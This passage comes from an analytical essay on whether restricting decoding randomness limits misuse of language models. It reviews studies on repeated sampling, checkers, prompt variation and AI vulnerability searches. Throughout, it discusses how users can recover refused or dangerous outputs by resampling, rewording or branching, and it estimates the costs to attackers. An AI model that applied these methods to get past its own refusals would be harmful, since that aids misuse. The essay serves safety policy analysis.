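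Neither approach helps much when the model's greedy response already complies. With greedy decoding, models did not clearly refuse between 12% and 26% of the same 1,000 harmful requests, depending on the model. Some of those responses were probably harmless, but under a general restriction, any dangerous ones would appear on the first attempt. Refusal-gated decoding would pass these requests to random sampling, where the model might refuse once or twice before complying. In the example of 100 requests, nearly all of the ten that the model leans towards accepting would still succeed within five attempts. Howard and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave it to the model's training or a separate filter to determine which requests are refused.

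## Whether repeated attempts recover what one attempt misses

A user whose request fails can send it again. Under ideal greedy decoding, the same prompt always gives the same output, so premise 2 is true for anyone who only repeats a prompt. Milder restrictions leave some randomness, so each new attempt is another chance to succeed. How much the user gains depends on how quickly the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts, and on whether the user can recognise a success.

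### How success grows with the number of attempts

In 2024, Brown and colleagues measured this growth on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real bugs in public software projects. They gave DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open-weight model, up to 250 attempts at each bug and checked every attempt with the project's own tests. The model fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time, which combined two stronger models, fixed 43% with one attempt. Each attempt by DeepSeek cost about 0.7 cents, so 250 attempts at one bug cost $1.80.

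Some weaker models gained proportionally more from repeated attempts. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems with one attempt at each and 7.1% with 10,000. But repetition does little when the chance of success is practically zero. Eight models from the Pythia family solved none of the same problems in 10,000 attempts, perhaps because their training data contained little code.

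Researchers can now predict such curves fairly well for small models. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models with different amounts of computation and fitted this formula to their results:

$$\log(-\log Q) = \log A + \alpha \log C + \beta \log k + \delta \log C \log k$$

Here *Q* is pass@k, *C* is the amount of training computation, *k* is the number of attempts, and the other letters are constants. For a single model, *C* is fixed and the formula reduces to the power law that Schaeffer and colleagues studied, in which −log *Q* is proportional to $k^{-b}$. The last term makes *b* depend on *C*. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, models with more training computation had steeper curves, meaning a larger *b*. If pass@1 is 30%, 32 attempts raise the success rate to 65%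 when *b* = 0.3 and to 81% when *b* = 0.5.

Krajewski and colleagues fitted the constants using smaller models and at most 32 attempts. On results outside that range, the predictions were off by 2.8 percentage points on average. If the pattern continues, repeated attempts will help users of better-trained models more, which would weaken premise 2. But Brown and colleagues had found roughly the same slope for small and large models within a family. And the formula describes models before any reinforcement learning, which tends to concentrate probability on fewer solutions and could flatten the curve again.

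### Low and mixed temperatures

Users can still repeat their attempts under a temperature cap, but the cap may make each attempt less productive. The data in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* help show when this happens. They usually include 1,500 responses per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures, from four open-weight models with up to 20 billion parameters.

For nearly every question, either the greedy answer was right and success fell as the temperature rose, or the greedy answer was wrong and success rose to a single peak before falling. In the second group, success on many of the easier questions peaked at a temperature just above 0, so very little randomness was enough to move the model off its wrong answer. A low temperature cap would hardly slow down users asking these questions. It would slow them down more on harder questions, which tend to need a higher temperature and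 to have a narrower range of temperatures that work well.

Users may also solve more problems by spreading their attempts over several temperatures. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, gave four small Qwen3 models 1,024 attempts per problem at each of 12 temperatures from 0.1 to 1.2. Across five sets of problems, the models solved an average of 7.3 percentage points more of the problems than with 1,024 attempts at a temperature of 0.6 alone. This comparison overstates the benefit of mixing temperatures, because the mixture had 12 times as many attempts.

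Wu and colleagues also made a fairer comparison, using Qwen3-4B and the 30 problems from the 2025 AIME contest. Raising the number of attempts at T = 0.7 from 1,024 to 13,312 solved no further problems, while spreading a similar number over the different temperatures solved two more. The extra attempts at T = 0.7 at first seemed to help because some ended in the right number, but GPT-5 checked the working and judged these answers to be guesses.

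Luck may explain part of the difference between temperatures. In one example, the model solved a problem in two of 1,024 attempts at T = 0.7 and in none at T = 0.9. If its true chance of success were two in 1,024 at both temperatures, it would still fail all 1,024 attempts about 14% of the time.

*One Temperature to Rule Them All?* found a smaller benefit from mixing temperatures. The best mixture beat each fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some numbers of attempts, but a single temperature chosen to suit the number of attempts did almost as well. A provider that fixed one moderate temperature for everybody would therefore do little to limit a persistent user, and would have to set a very low one to have much effect.

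### Finding the right attempt

Even when a right answer appears among the attempts, the user still has to find it. For mathematics problems without an automatic checker, Brown and colleagues tried majority voting, which picks the most common answer, and a reward model, a second model trained to score responses. Accuracy with both methods levelled off somewhere between 100 and several hundred attempts. As attempts increased from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems for which Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one right answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the share for which the best selection method picked a right answer rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

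Majority voting eventually stops improving with more samples, because a rare right answer does not change which answer is most common. A user who can only choose answers by majority vote gets the model's most common answer, which a decoding restriction would usually still allow.

A checker that judges each attempt separately can pick out rare right answers, but the wrong answers it accepts can outnumber them. Suppose that a user makes 1,000 attempts, 1% of them are right, and the checker accepts every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones. It then accepts all 10 right answers and about 50 of the 990 wrong ones, so about one in six accepted answers is right.

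Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derived an exact formula for a user who picks one of the accepted answers at random. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt is right, τ the chance that the checker accepts a right answer, and *f* the chance that it accepts a wrong one. The chance that it accepts any given attempt is then $s = \tau p + f(1-p)$, and the chance of ending up with a right answer after *N* attempts is

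$$S_N = \frac{\tau p}{s}\left(1 - (1-s)^N\right)$$

The first factor is the share of accepted answers that are right, and the second is the chance that the checker accepts at least one answer. More attempts raise only the second factor. The table applies the formula to the example above.

| Attempts | Chance of a right answer somewhere | Chance that the chosen answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
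| 10 | 9.6% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 16.8% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 16.8% |

After about 100 attempts, the user can get better results only by using a better checker. If the checker accepted 0.1% of wrong answers instead of 5%, it would pass the 10 right answers and only about one wrong answer.

Now suppose that a decoding restriction lowers the share of right answers from 1% to 0.1%. Among 1,000 attempts, the checker passes one right answer and 50 wrong ones. The user can still get 10 right answers by making 10,000 attempts, but the checker will also pass about 500 wrong ones. The restriction therefore multiplies the number of attempts needed by ten and raises the number of accepted answers per right one from six to 51. With a perfect checker, only the number of attempts would increase.

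Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed that there is a limit to what repeated attempts can achieve on short programming tasks. They accepted a program if it passed the task's standard tests, then used a much larger set of tests to check whether it was correct. Some weak models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many attempts they made, because too many of their accepted programs were wrong.

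Extra attempts could even do harm, because mostly hard tasks remain after the first few attempts, and on those an accepted program is more likely to be wrong. When the harm from a wrong program was set at four times the benefit of a right one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for each of the four models Stroebl and colleagues plotted, even with free computing.

Stroebl and colleagues point out that the ceiling applies in any domain where the checker accepts some wrong answers. The low optimum is less general because it depends on how harmful a mistake is to the person making it. A company that ships a faulty program may lose a lot of money, while someone who tests a faulty attack program on their own computer may lose only a few seconds.

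Iyengar accepts the ceiling but adds that the share of wrong programs that pass the standard tests rises with a model's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, an early open-weight model, to 31% for GPT-4o. This is compatible with the finding that weak models have more wrong programs among those accepted, because weak models write far more wrong programs. But the rise suggests that a capable model's mistakes are harder to notice, so a checker that was good enough for one model may not be good enough for its successor.

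Using several checkers helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar examined eight language models judging answers to MATH-500, a set of competition problems. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight models. Taking the majority of nine judgements instead of a single one raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4% and hardly changed the final success rate. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, taking nine judgements helped by 4.8 percentage points with 64 attempts per question.

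Learned scorers have improved since 2024, but unevenly. Weaver, which combines many weaker judges and reward models, picked a right answer for 86% to 93% of MATH-500 problems. On GPQA it did so for only about 43%, compared with 46% to 49% for a single judge. A scorer that works well in mathematics may therefore work poorly in the sciences, where more of the worrying questions are.

### Searches for software flaws

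Computer security has the best automatic checks of any dangerous domain, because a program can often test a result within seconds. Defenders have published results from several large searches for flaws in widely used software, which show what repeated attempts achieve in practice.

Heelan (2025), in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, ran OpenAI's o3 model on part of the Linux operating system that contained a flaw Heelan already knew about. In 100 runs on about 3,300 lines of code, o3 found the flaw 8 times, reported no flaw 66 times and raised 28 false alarms. The published counts add up to 102, so at least one is slightly off. At that rate, nine runs give a better than even chance of finding the flaw. With greedy decoding, o3 might well have reported no flaw every time, since that was its most common result.

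When given about 12,000 lines of code, o3 found the known flaw in 1 of 100 runs. At that rate, it would need 69 runs for an even chance of finding the flaw at least once. But one of the other reports described a serious flaw that nobody had known about. Heelan put the ratio of useful to useless reports at about 1 to 50 and had to read them to tell which were useful. He wrote to a reader that even 99% nonsense would not matter if a mechanism could filter it out.

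Anthropic's searches in 2026 had such a mechanism. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, concentrated on errors in how programs use memory, which existing software can detect reliably. An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, had reported 112 such errors in the Firefox web browser, all of them real. Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic released only to selected organisations, then searched OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and FFmpeg, a video-processing program.

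| Model and target | Runs | Genuine finds | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, 3,300 lines of Linux | 100 | 8, all of one known flaw | 28 | not published |
| o3, 12,000 lines of Linux | 100 | 1 of the known flaw, 1 new | about 50 per useful report | not published |
| Mythos Preview, OpenBSD | about 1,000 | several dozen | not published | under $20,000 |
| Mythos Preview, FFmpeg | several hundred | several | none | about $10,000 |

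The run that found the most serious OpenBSD flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be. The cost of finding the flaw is therefore closer to the whole $20,000, less whatever the other findings were worth. Each Anthropic run also examined a different part of the program rather than simply repeating one prompt, so only some of what this large search found comes from sampling randomness.

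Results from outside Anthropic suggest that false alarms are manageable in wider use. A month after giving Mythos Preview to its first partners, Anthropic reported that they had found more than ten thousand serious flaws in their own software. Cloudflare, which runs a large share of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 flaws of all kinds and considered the model's false alarm rate better than human testers'.

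Even a very large search can fail. Carlini and colleagues report that several thousand scans of the Linux kernel produced no working attack from outside the machine, although Mythos Preview found flaws and built attacks that require an existing account. They attribute the failure to the system's layered defences, which more runs did not overcome.

The number of runs also understates how often a model tries, because an agent can retry a failed step within a run. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 runs and averaged 22 steps. Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

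Each of these runs could use up to 100 million tokens, and performance was still rising at that limit. AISI reports elsewhere that recent models benefit most from higher token limits. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed the same attack in 6 of 10 runs and a second, previously unsolved one in 3 of 10, according to an AISI post quoted in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). Ten runs per attack are too few to show with confidence that the success rates differ, but a 30% chance of success per run gives a 66% chance of at least one success in three runs.

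### Where failed attempts are expensive

Some security flaws are harder to check automatically. Errors of logic, such as a login page that lets in the wrong person, do not make the program do anything that a detector would recognise as forbidden. Carlini and colleagues therefore have no near-perfect check for these flaws and have to rely more on judgement. Their human reviewers gave exactly the same severity rating as the model for 89% of 198 reported flaws of all kinds, which is encouraging, but each review takes an expert's time.

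Repeated attempts are harder on a live network, because a failed attempt may alert its defenders. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Suppose a real network's defenders shut out an attacker after three failures. With a 30% chance per attempt, the attacker would succeed 66% of the time. If a decoding restriction lowered that chance to 3%, the attacker would succeed 9% of the time and could not make up the difference by paying for more attempts.

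Checking an answer in biology is often slow and expensive. A computer cannot test laboratory instructions by running them, so someone has to carry them out, which can take weeks and requires equipment, materials and skill. The result can also be misleading, because a mistake in the lab can make an experiment fail even when the instructions are right. Software can predict some biological results, but its predictions are sometimes wrong and cover only parts of a project.

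In the earlier example, if an AI judge accepts 5% of wrong answers and 1% of answers are right, a user needs an average of six experiments for each success. At two weeks per experiment, that takes about three months. If a restriction lowers the share of right answers to 0.1%, the average rises to 51 experiments, or almost two years. A well-equipped group could run many experiments at once, and an expert could reject some of the wrong answers by reading them. But the people who would gain most from a model's help lack that expertise, so they are the least able to check its answers.

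This argument applies when a model helps with uncertain or original work. When a model only has to repeat well-established facts, its answers are likely to be right at any temperature, so a checker may have few wrong answers to filter out.

### A barrier or a higher bill

Whether a lower success rate stops a user depends first on how hard the task was without the restriction. The table compares a user with 1,000 independent attempts and a perfect checker before and after a restriction that makes each attempt ten times less likely to succeed.

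| Original chance per attempt | Success without the restriction | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | over 99.9% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 0.1% |

The restriction matters most for tasks of intermediate difficulty. It makes no difference to the easiest task and little to the hardest, which the user would almost certainly have failed anyway. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* reaches the same conclusion about any change in sampling settings. It calculates that the tasks sensitive to such a change span only about a factor of 20 in difficulty, centred roughly on the number of attempts the user can make.

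A user with more money can move that range. If the OpenBSD search had needed ten times as many runs, it would have cost up to $200,000, which a government or a successful criminal group could afford. Drew Breunig, quoted by Willison (2026), describes security as a spending contest in which defenders have to spend more tokens finding flaws than attackers spend exploiting them. Restricting everyone's sampling would raise costs for both sides, so it might not improve the defenders' position.

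Carlini and colleagues make a similar distinction between defences that make an attack impossible and those that only make it tedious. They expect the second kind to weaken considerably, because models can work through tedious steps quickly and in large numbers. For tasks whose results are easy to check reliably, a decoding restriction that leaves some randomness is a defence of the second kind, and premise 2 is mostly false. The premise is much more plausible where each attempt uses up something scarce, such as weeks in a laboratory or the few chances before a network's defenders respond. A provider could also make attempts scarce by limiting the number of requests, as long as users could not get around the limit by opening more accounts.

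The protection may also be short-lived, because new models can raise the success rate by more than a restriction lowers it. Opus 4.6 turned known Firefox flaws into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. If the number of attempts was similar, the success rate rose about ninetyfold. Even with a restriction that cut its success rate tenfold, the new model would then succeed about nine times as often as the old model did without one.

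## Getting variety without sampling randomness

A user who always gets the same answer can change the question. According to Premise 3, this does not help much, because users have no good substitute for the variety that random sampling provides.

One objection to restricting sampling randomness is that users can still get variety by changing the prompt. Under greedy decoding, which has no sampling randomness, a language model gives exactly one response to each prompt. But a short program can send a thousand different prompts for the same task, and if they lead to different responses, the user has a thousand attempts again. The program can even pick the prompts at random, and the provider cannot switch off that randomness because it is in the user's own software.

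Suppose that greedy decoding solves a programming task for 2% of the ways a user might word it. Sending one wording 35 times has a 2% chance of success, the same as sending it once. Sending 35 independently chosen wordings has a chance of about 51%, the same as taking 35 random samples that each have a 2% chance. On these assumptions, the restriction only adds the work of producing 35 wordings, which a language model can also do.

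Rewording a prompt sometimes changes what a model does. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues, 2026), small models learned to follow a chain of variables that began at a fork with two plausible branches. The training examples showed the right branch but not the reason for choosing it, and the models apparently learned to rely on irrelevant cues. Changes to the prompt that kept its meaning could switch the branch a model took. Joshi and colleagues found that models that looked perfectly reliable on standard prompts often failed when the same instructions were reworded or reordered.

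### When rewordings fail together

The 51% figure depends on the rewordings succeeding or failing independently. If they tend to fail on the same tasks, adding more rewordings will help less. The table shows five sets of tasks for which a randomly chosen wording succeeds 2% of the time on average.

| Tasks that any wording can solve | Wordings that work on those tasks | Solved with 35 wordings | Solved with 350 wordings |
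|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2% | 51% | over 99% |
| 50% | 4% | 38% | 50% |
| 20% | 10% | 19% | 20% |
| 4% | 50% | 4% | 4% |
| 2% | 100% | 2% | 2% |

In the last row, the model can do a task either with every wording or with none, so rewording it doesn't help the user. An evaluator who tried only one wording of each task could not tell these five cases apart.

Failures can also be correlated within one task. If 35 wordings fall into seven groups of five, and all the wordings in a group lead to the same response, the user has made only seven distinct attempts. The chance of success is then 13%, and the user would need about 175 wordings for an even chance.

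### Changing the plan as well as the words

Users can make a model's attempts at a problem less alike by suggesting different ways to solve it. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*, added five kinds of text to mathematics and programming problems. These included ideas about an unrelated subject, such as baking, and exact copies of the problem. With 40 attempts by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, ideas about how to solve the problem helped most, rewordings helped less, and unrelated ideas and exact copies did not help.

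Rewording still helped somewhat. In a separate test with ten attempts at each programming problem, the best rewording method increased the share of problems solved by 6.5% to 13.7% in relative terms, depending on the model.

In the main comparison, GPT-4o-mini made 100 attempts per problem at T = 0.6. The table shows the percentage of problems it solved at least once when the prompt stayed the same, when each attempt included an idea from GPT-4o-mini itself, and when the ideas came from four models.

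| Test | Same prompt | Its own ideas | Ideas from four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | 78.5 | 83.5 | 87.0 |
| MATH | 73.0 | 76.0 | 79.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 90.9 | 93.3 | 95.1 |

The MMLU-Pro gain could come from more varied guessing, since a multiple-choice question has few possible answers. Guessing is less likely to explain the programming result, but the differences there are only four to seven problems out of 164.

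Wang, Chen and colleagues also ran HumanEval at five temperatures from 0 to 1.4. Varied prompts did better than a repeated prompt at every temperature, including 0, where there is no sampling randomness. But results with varied prompts also improved as the temperature rose, which suggests that the two kinds of variety are partly complementary. The best result with varied instructions was 2.6% above the repeated prompt's best result at any temperature.

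Changing the prompt between attempts can raise the chance that at least one succeeds. Let *f* be the chance that an attempt fails with a particular prompt, and let E stand for the average over prompts. A user who picks one prompt and repeats it N times fails every time with probability $E[f^N]$. A user who picks a new prompt for each attempt fails every time with probability $(E[f])^N$, which is never larger. If half the prompts fail 10% of the time and the other half always fail, five attempts all fail about 50% of the time with one repeated prompt and about 5% of the time with new prompts. Under greedy decoding, *f* is either 0 or 1 for each prompt, so a user whose first attempt fails can succeed only by changing the prompt.

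*Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (Wang, Cassano and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to programming with a method called PlanSearch. The method prompts a model for a few observations about a problem, usually three to six. It forms every set of up to two of these, including the empty set, and prompts the model for new observations based on each set. It combines the new observations in the same way, then prompts for a plan based on each combination and a second plan on the assumption that the first is wrong. The model then turns every plan into a program.

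This process creates many different prompts without random draws. Four observations give 11 sets: one empty set, four single observations and six pairs. If each set leads to four new observations, there are 121 combinations at the second stage and 242 programs. The user needs only ordinary access to the model and a way to test the programs.

On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 40.3% of problems with one ordinary attempt, 55.6% with 200 ordinary attempts, and 77.0% with 200 *PlanSearch* attempts. A *PlanSearch* attempt uses about six times as many tokens as an ordinary one (1,428 compared with 244), but *PlanSearch* still solved more problems when both methods had the same token limit, as long as that limit was at least 10,000 per problem. That is enough for about 41 ordinary attempts or seven *PlanSearch* attempts.

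These results are limited evidence about greedy decoding for two reasons. The Claude runs used a temperature of 0.9, so they combined varied prompts with random sampling. o1-mini, an early reasoning model, gained almost nothing from *PlanSearch*, solving 91.3% of problems with it and 90.8% with 200 ordinary attempts. Models that already try several approaches within one response may have less to gain from plans supplied by a program.

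In another experiment in the same paper, GPT-4o-mini wrote five solution ideas for each of 75 problems, and then 25 programs for each idea. For a given idea, the share of programs that worked tended towards either 0% or 100%, so randomness in writing the program usually made little difference once the idea was fixed. A model using greedy decoding would therefore probably succeed if given a good idea, although it might not have thought of that idea itself.

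### Branching at the first token

Someone who can choose the first token of a response can get different responses without changing the prompt. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, Wang and Zhou (2024) took the ten most likely first tokens and continued from each with greedy decoding. The method uses no random draws, so running it twice gives the same ten responses.

They tested it on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, using models not yet trained to follow instructions, and compared it with a majority vote over ten random samples.

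| Model | Greedy decoding | Ten random samples | Ten first tokens, then greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 9.9% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| PaLM-2 Large | 34.8% | 40.6% | 63.2% |

The most likely first token often led directly to an answer, while less likely ones sometimes led the model to work through the problem first. PaLM-2 Large wrongly answered "odd" under greedy decoding when asked whether the actor Nicolas Cage was born in an even or an odd year. When it started from a different first token, the model gave his birth year as 1964 and correctly concluded that it was even.

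Part of the improvement came from choosing well among the ten responses. Wang and Zhou chose by how confident the model was in the tokens of its final answer. On the first 100 GSM8K problems, this gave PaLM-2 Large an accuracy of 72%, compared with 44% for ordinary greedy decoding and 37% for choosing the response with the highest overall probability. Today's models usually show their working without branching, so branching to make them do so should help less than it did in 2024.

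Nguyen and colleagues found a similar benefit in small models they trained on worked mathematics solutions. As training went on, success on a single attempt kept rising, but success over many attempts began to fall. Starting each attempt with one of the eight likeliest first tokens recovered much of the loss, and it worked better than raising the temperature, especially with 8 to 32 attempts. The models could evidently still produce the missing solutions, but training had made them less likely to start with the tokens that led there. The experiment did not test whether continuing greedily from those first tokens would work as well as sampling.

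Different first tokens do not always lead to different solutions. According to *GCoT-Decoding* (2026), the most likely first tokens often lead to very similar wrong answers. Its method therefore picks first tokens spread further down the probability ranking and continues from each with greedy decoding. It then goes back to the first point in each response where the model was least confident and branches again.

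This route is weak because it requires access that the provider of a hosted model can withhold, by stopping users from choosing tokens or seeing the alternatives. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can choose its tokens, but can also turn random sampling back on. Adding noise inside the network has the same weakness. *Noisy Parallel Approximate Decoding for Conditional Recurrent Language Model* (2016) tested this method in machine translation, where 50 greedy runs with noise improved on ordinary greedy decoding by much more than 50 random samples did.

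### Feeding results back into the prompt

An external program can also build each prompt from the results of earlier ones. Google DeepMind's evolutionary systems FunSearch and AlphaEvolve do this. They keep a collection of programs, score each one automatically and show some of the better ones to a model, which tries to improve on them. The user needs a good automatic checker but no control over how the model samples tokens.

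Both systems use models that sample at random, so their results do not show how well a greedy model would do. The search could in principle still work with one, because every useful new program changes the next prompt. If the model returned a program already in the collection, the search could get stuck. The user's software could then choose different examples for the next prompt, at random if necessary.

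An agent doesn't need such a system to get new input, because the result of each command or test becomes part of its next prompt. So even an agent that uses greedy decoding can try a different approach after an error.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested agents at temperature 0 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs. It used two agent programs, a minimal one called nano-agent and a more elaborate one called R2E-Gym, and ran each combination ten times. The table gives the average percentage of bugs fixed at each model developer's suggested temperature and at 0.

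| Model and agent program | Suggested temperature | Score at that temperature | Score at T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5 | 63.8 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 0.2 | 34.9 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9 | 22.3 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4 | 20.4 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 1.0 | 34.4 | 19.2 |

Devstral-2, the strongest of these models, lost nothing when its temperature was lowered from 0.2 to 0, although 0.2 is already low. DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B with further training for this kind of work, lost between a third and almost half of its score. With R2E-Gym, the restriction eliminated its advantage over the original model. Tool feedback was evidently not enough to replace random sampling for DeepSWE-preview, at least within a single run.

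### Rounding errors at temperature 0

These agents behaved differently across the ten runs at temperature 0. With nano-agent, DeepSWE-preview fixed between 18.2% and 21.4% of the bugs, and the spread between runs was no smaller at temperature 0 than at the suggested settings. Two runs on the same bug often diverged within the first few per cent of their tokens. Some of this variation came from arithmetic, and some may have come from the tools.

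Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab identified server load as the main cause of the variation in hosted models. A server processes several users' requests together, and the load changes the size of the group, which affects the order of the additions.

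The differences are tiny, so they matter only when two tokens are almost tied. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, a recipe calls for "sugar, flour, and" a third ingredient. The model gives "eggs" a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499. A small rounding difference can reverse their order, which may change everything the model writes afterwards.

Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times, at temperature 0, to describe the physicist Richard Feynman. The model gave 80 different responses, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

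So even the claim that repetition gains nothing under greedy decoding is not quite true in practice. The results from Bjarnason and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much a second attempt is worth. If bug *i* has a chance $p_i$ of being fixed in each run, and the bugs vary independently, the variance in the number fixed is

$$\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)$$

The variance in the number of bugs fixed per run equals the expected number of bugs that an agent fails to fix in one run and then fixes in a second. For DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent at temperature 0, the standard deviation across ten runs was 1.0 percentage point, or five bugs out of 500. The variance is therefore 25, and a second run should fix about 25 more bugs, raising the total from about 20% to 25%. Ten runs give only a loose estimate of the standard deviation, so the real gain could easily be half or twice as large.

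In a long task, rounding differences have many opportunities to change the output. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that greedy responses also change with the number and version of the graphics processors running the model. The effect is especially large in reasoning models, where a small difference in an early token can lead to a different line of reasoning.

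However, rounding is a poor way to search for a rare answer. It can determine whether the model writes "eggs" or "butter", but it cannot change a refusal that has 98% of the probability. The user also cannot control it. Most of the variety it produces may be in wording, as with Feynman's birthplace.

A provider can remove this variation by making the order of the additions independent of the load. When Thinking Machines Lab did so, all 1,000 responses about Feynman were identical. In a test with a smaller model, however, the change increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of about 34% for a later version in SGLang, another program for running models. Even with strict repeatability, a user can still get different responses by changing the prompt.

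### What different prompts may miss

A supporter of premise 3 can reply that varying the prompt may not produce the same responses as sampling. Sampling at T = 1 can produce any response, while greedy decoding produces a particular response only if the user finds a prompt that makes every token in that response the most likely next token.

Finding that prompt may require knowledge that the user doesn't have. Wang, Cassano and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini short descriptions of working programs, and even a ten-token description made success much more likely. But writing those descriptions required already having a working program. A fairer test of what an uninformed user could do is to let the model supply its own hints. In the results from Wang, Chen and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini's own ideas gave slightly more than half the benefit of ideas from four models on two of the three tests, and exactly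 half on the third.

Missing facts may also be harder to recover this way than missing methods. A new plan can lead a model to use a different algorithm, but it is less clear what plan would help it recall a name that it ranks second. Sampling at T = 1 would produce that name fairly often. The studies of varied prompts mostly used mathematics and programming, so they provide little evidence about recalling facts.

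Joshi and colleagues report that methods that explore several lines of reasoning lose much of their accuracy under deterministic decoding. Self-consistency was bound to lose accuracy, because it takes a majority vote over repeated runs of the same prompt, and deterministic decoding gives the same answer each time. The drop in accuracy for tree-of-thought, which builds on several partial solutions, is better evidence that external search works less well without randomness.

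Varied prompts can also find answers that sampling misses. With 200 attempts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored more than 20 points higher using *PlanSearch* than using ordinary sampling, which suggests that some plans were too unlikely for ordinary sampling to produce. How much either method misses probably depends on the task.

Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran the closest thing to a direct test in *Roll the dice & look before you leap*. They trained small models on four artificial tasks that each have many right answers. In one, the model learned which "children" belonged to which "parents" in a network and had to name two children and the parent they shared. The score was the share of responses that were correct, did not appear in the training data and did not repeat another response.

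In some versions, every training example began with a string of random characters unrelated to the answer. Nagarajan and colleagues then gave the trained model new random strings and used greedy decoding. Changing the string was enough to make the model produce many different correct answers. This worked about as well as temperature sampling, and sometimes better. Longer strings worked better than short ones.

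In two of the tasks, the smaller model did better with random strings than with ordinary sampling only when top-k was on. Top-k itself restricts decoding, so in those cases the strings restored variety that top-k had removed.

The method needs special training, and Nagarajan and colleagues do not know whether it would work on realistic tasks. A result from Wang, Chen and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that it would. When they added random passages of poetry to programming prompts, GPT-4o-mini solved 81.6% of the problems within 100 attempts, compared with 82.1% without the poetry. Models without this training seem to need variety related to the problem.

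### Comparing the two at equal cost

Premise 3 is therefore doubtful for programming and mathematics, where a user can generate different plans automatically and test the results with a checker. But none of these experiments measures how much capability a determined user would lose under greedy decoding. *PlanSearch* was compared with repeated sampling at equal compute, but both used random sampling. Wang and Zhou used greedy decoding but chose among the responses differently for each method. The comparison by Wang, Chen and colleagues that included temperature 0 matched methods by number of attempts, without counting the compute used to generate ideas.

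A better experiment would give the same model the same tasks under three conditions:

- random sampling at the developer's suggested temperature, with one fixed prompt;
- greedy decoding with a different prompt for each attempt;
- random sampling with a different prompt for each attempt.

The same checker would judge all the responses. Under greedy decoding, the model would also have to write its plans and rewordings greedily, because otherwise the prompts would introduce sampling randomness. The researchers would also need to remove rounding differences, using the methods from Thinking Machines Lab or LMSYS.

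Each condition should have the same budget in money or computing time, including what is used to produce the prompts, because this could change the result considerably. At the token counts reported for *PlanSearch*, 100,000 tokens are enough for about 410 ordinary samples but only 70 planned attempts. If each ordinary sample has a 0.2% chance of success, 410 of them have a 56% chance of at least one success. The planned attempts would need a success rate of about 1.2% each to match that. Simple rewordings use much less of the budget to produce, but they are more likely to fail together.

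The tasks should range from ones the model solves about once in ten samples to ones it solves about once in a thousand, because a restriction matters most at intermediate difficulty. They should include both factual questions and programming problems. The researchers could record which tasks each method solves at several budgets.

If greedy decoding with varied prompts needed ten times the budget to solve as many tasks as sampling, the restriction would increase the resources a user needs without preventing the user from solving those tasks. The strongest support for premise 3 would be a gap that remained at any budget, particularly on tasks that sampling solved fairly often.

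## Ways in which less randomness can raise risk

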